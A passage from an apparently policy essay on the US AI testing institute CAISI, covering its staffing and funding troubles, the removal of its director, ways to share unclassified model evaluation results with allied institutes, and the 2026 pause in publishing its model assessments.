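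American officials know that they too have trouble recruiting experts. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in industry, and that it should recruit talented people for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The bill then before the House would have given CAISI $20 million a year, but its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought CAISI needed closer to $100 million. Outside experts can also join as guest researchers, one of several routes listed in NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. The White House removed Collin Burns as CAISI's director after four days, partly out of hostility to his former employer. His removal may put off some of the industry researchers that tours of duty are meant to attract.

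### Evidence that needs no clearance

Governments could avoid much of the problem by producing evidence that anyone can read. CAISI and AISI could run a joint set of AI research tasks on a model, with the developer's consent, and send allies the scores and the test settings. Foreign nationals on AISI's staff could work on the results, and so could a small institute in Canberra with no DV holders.

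Such evidence would not cover what happens inside a foreign laboratory, or inside an American one that refused consent. Cleared officials could fill part of the gap by asking uncleared colleagues to run an experiment without telling them why. If an intercept suggested that a laboratory had found a better way for agents to plan their work, AISI scientists could test the idea on an open model. But the scientists might guess where the idea came from, as might a foreign intelligence service that heard about the experiment.

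The United States has recently moved away from publishing evidence openly. In June 2026 the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and publication had not resumed in November. Some analysts expect CAISI to share less with outside researchers if the security agencies gain more control of it.

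The administration has a better reason to withhold a report on a model's hacking skills than to withhold the model's score on AI research tasks. A rule that withheld both would leave an ally's uncleared testers with nothing from CAISI to examine, and the two or three people allowed to read the classified version would have to answer every question about research automation.
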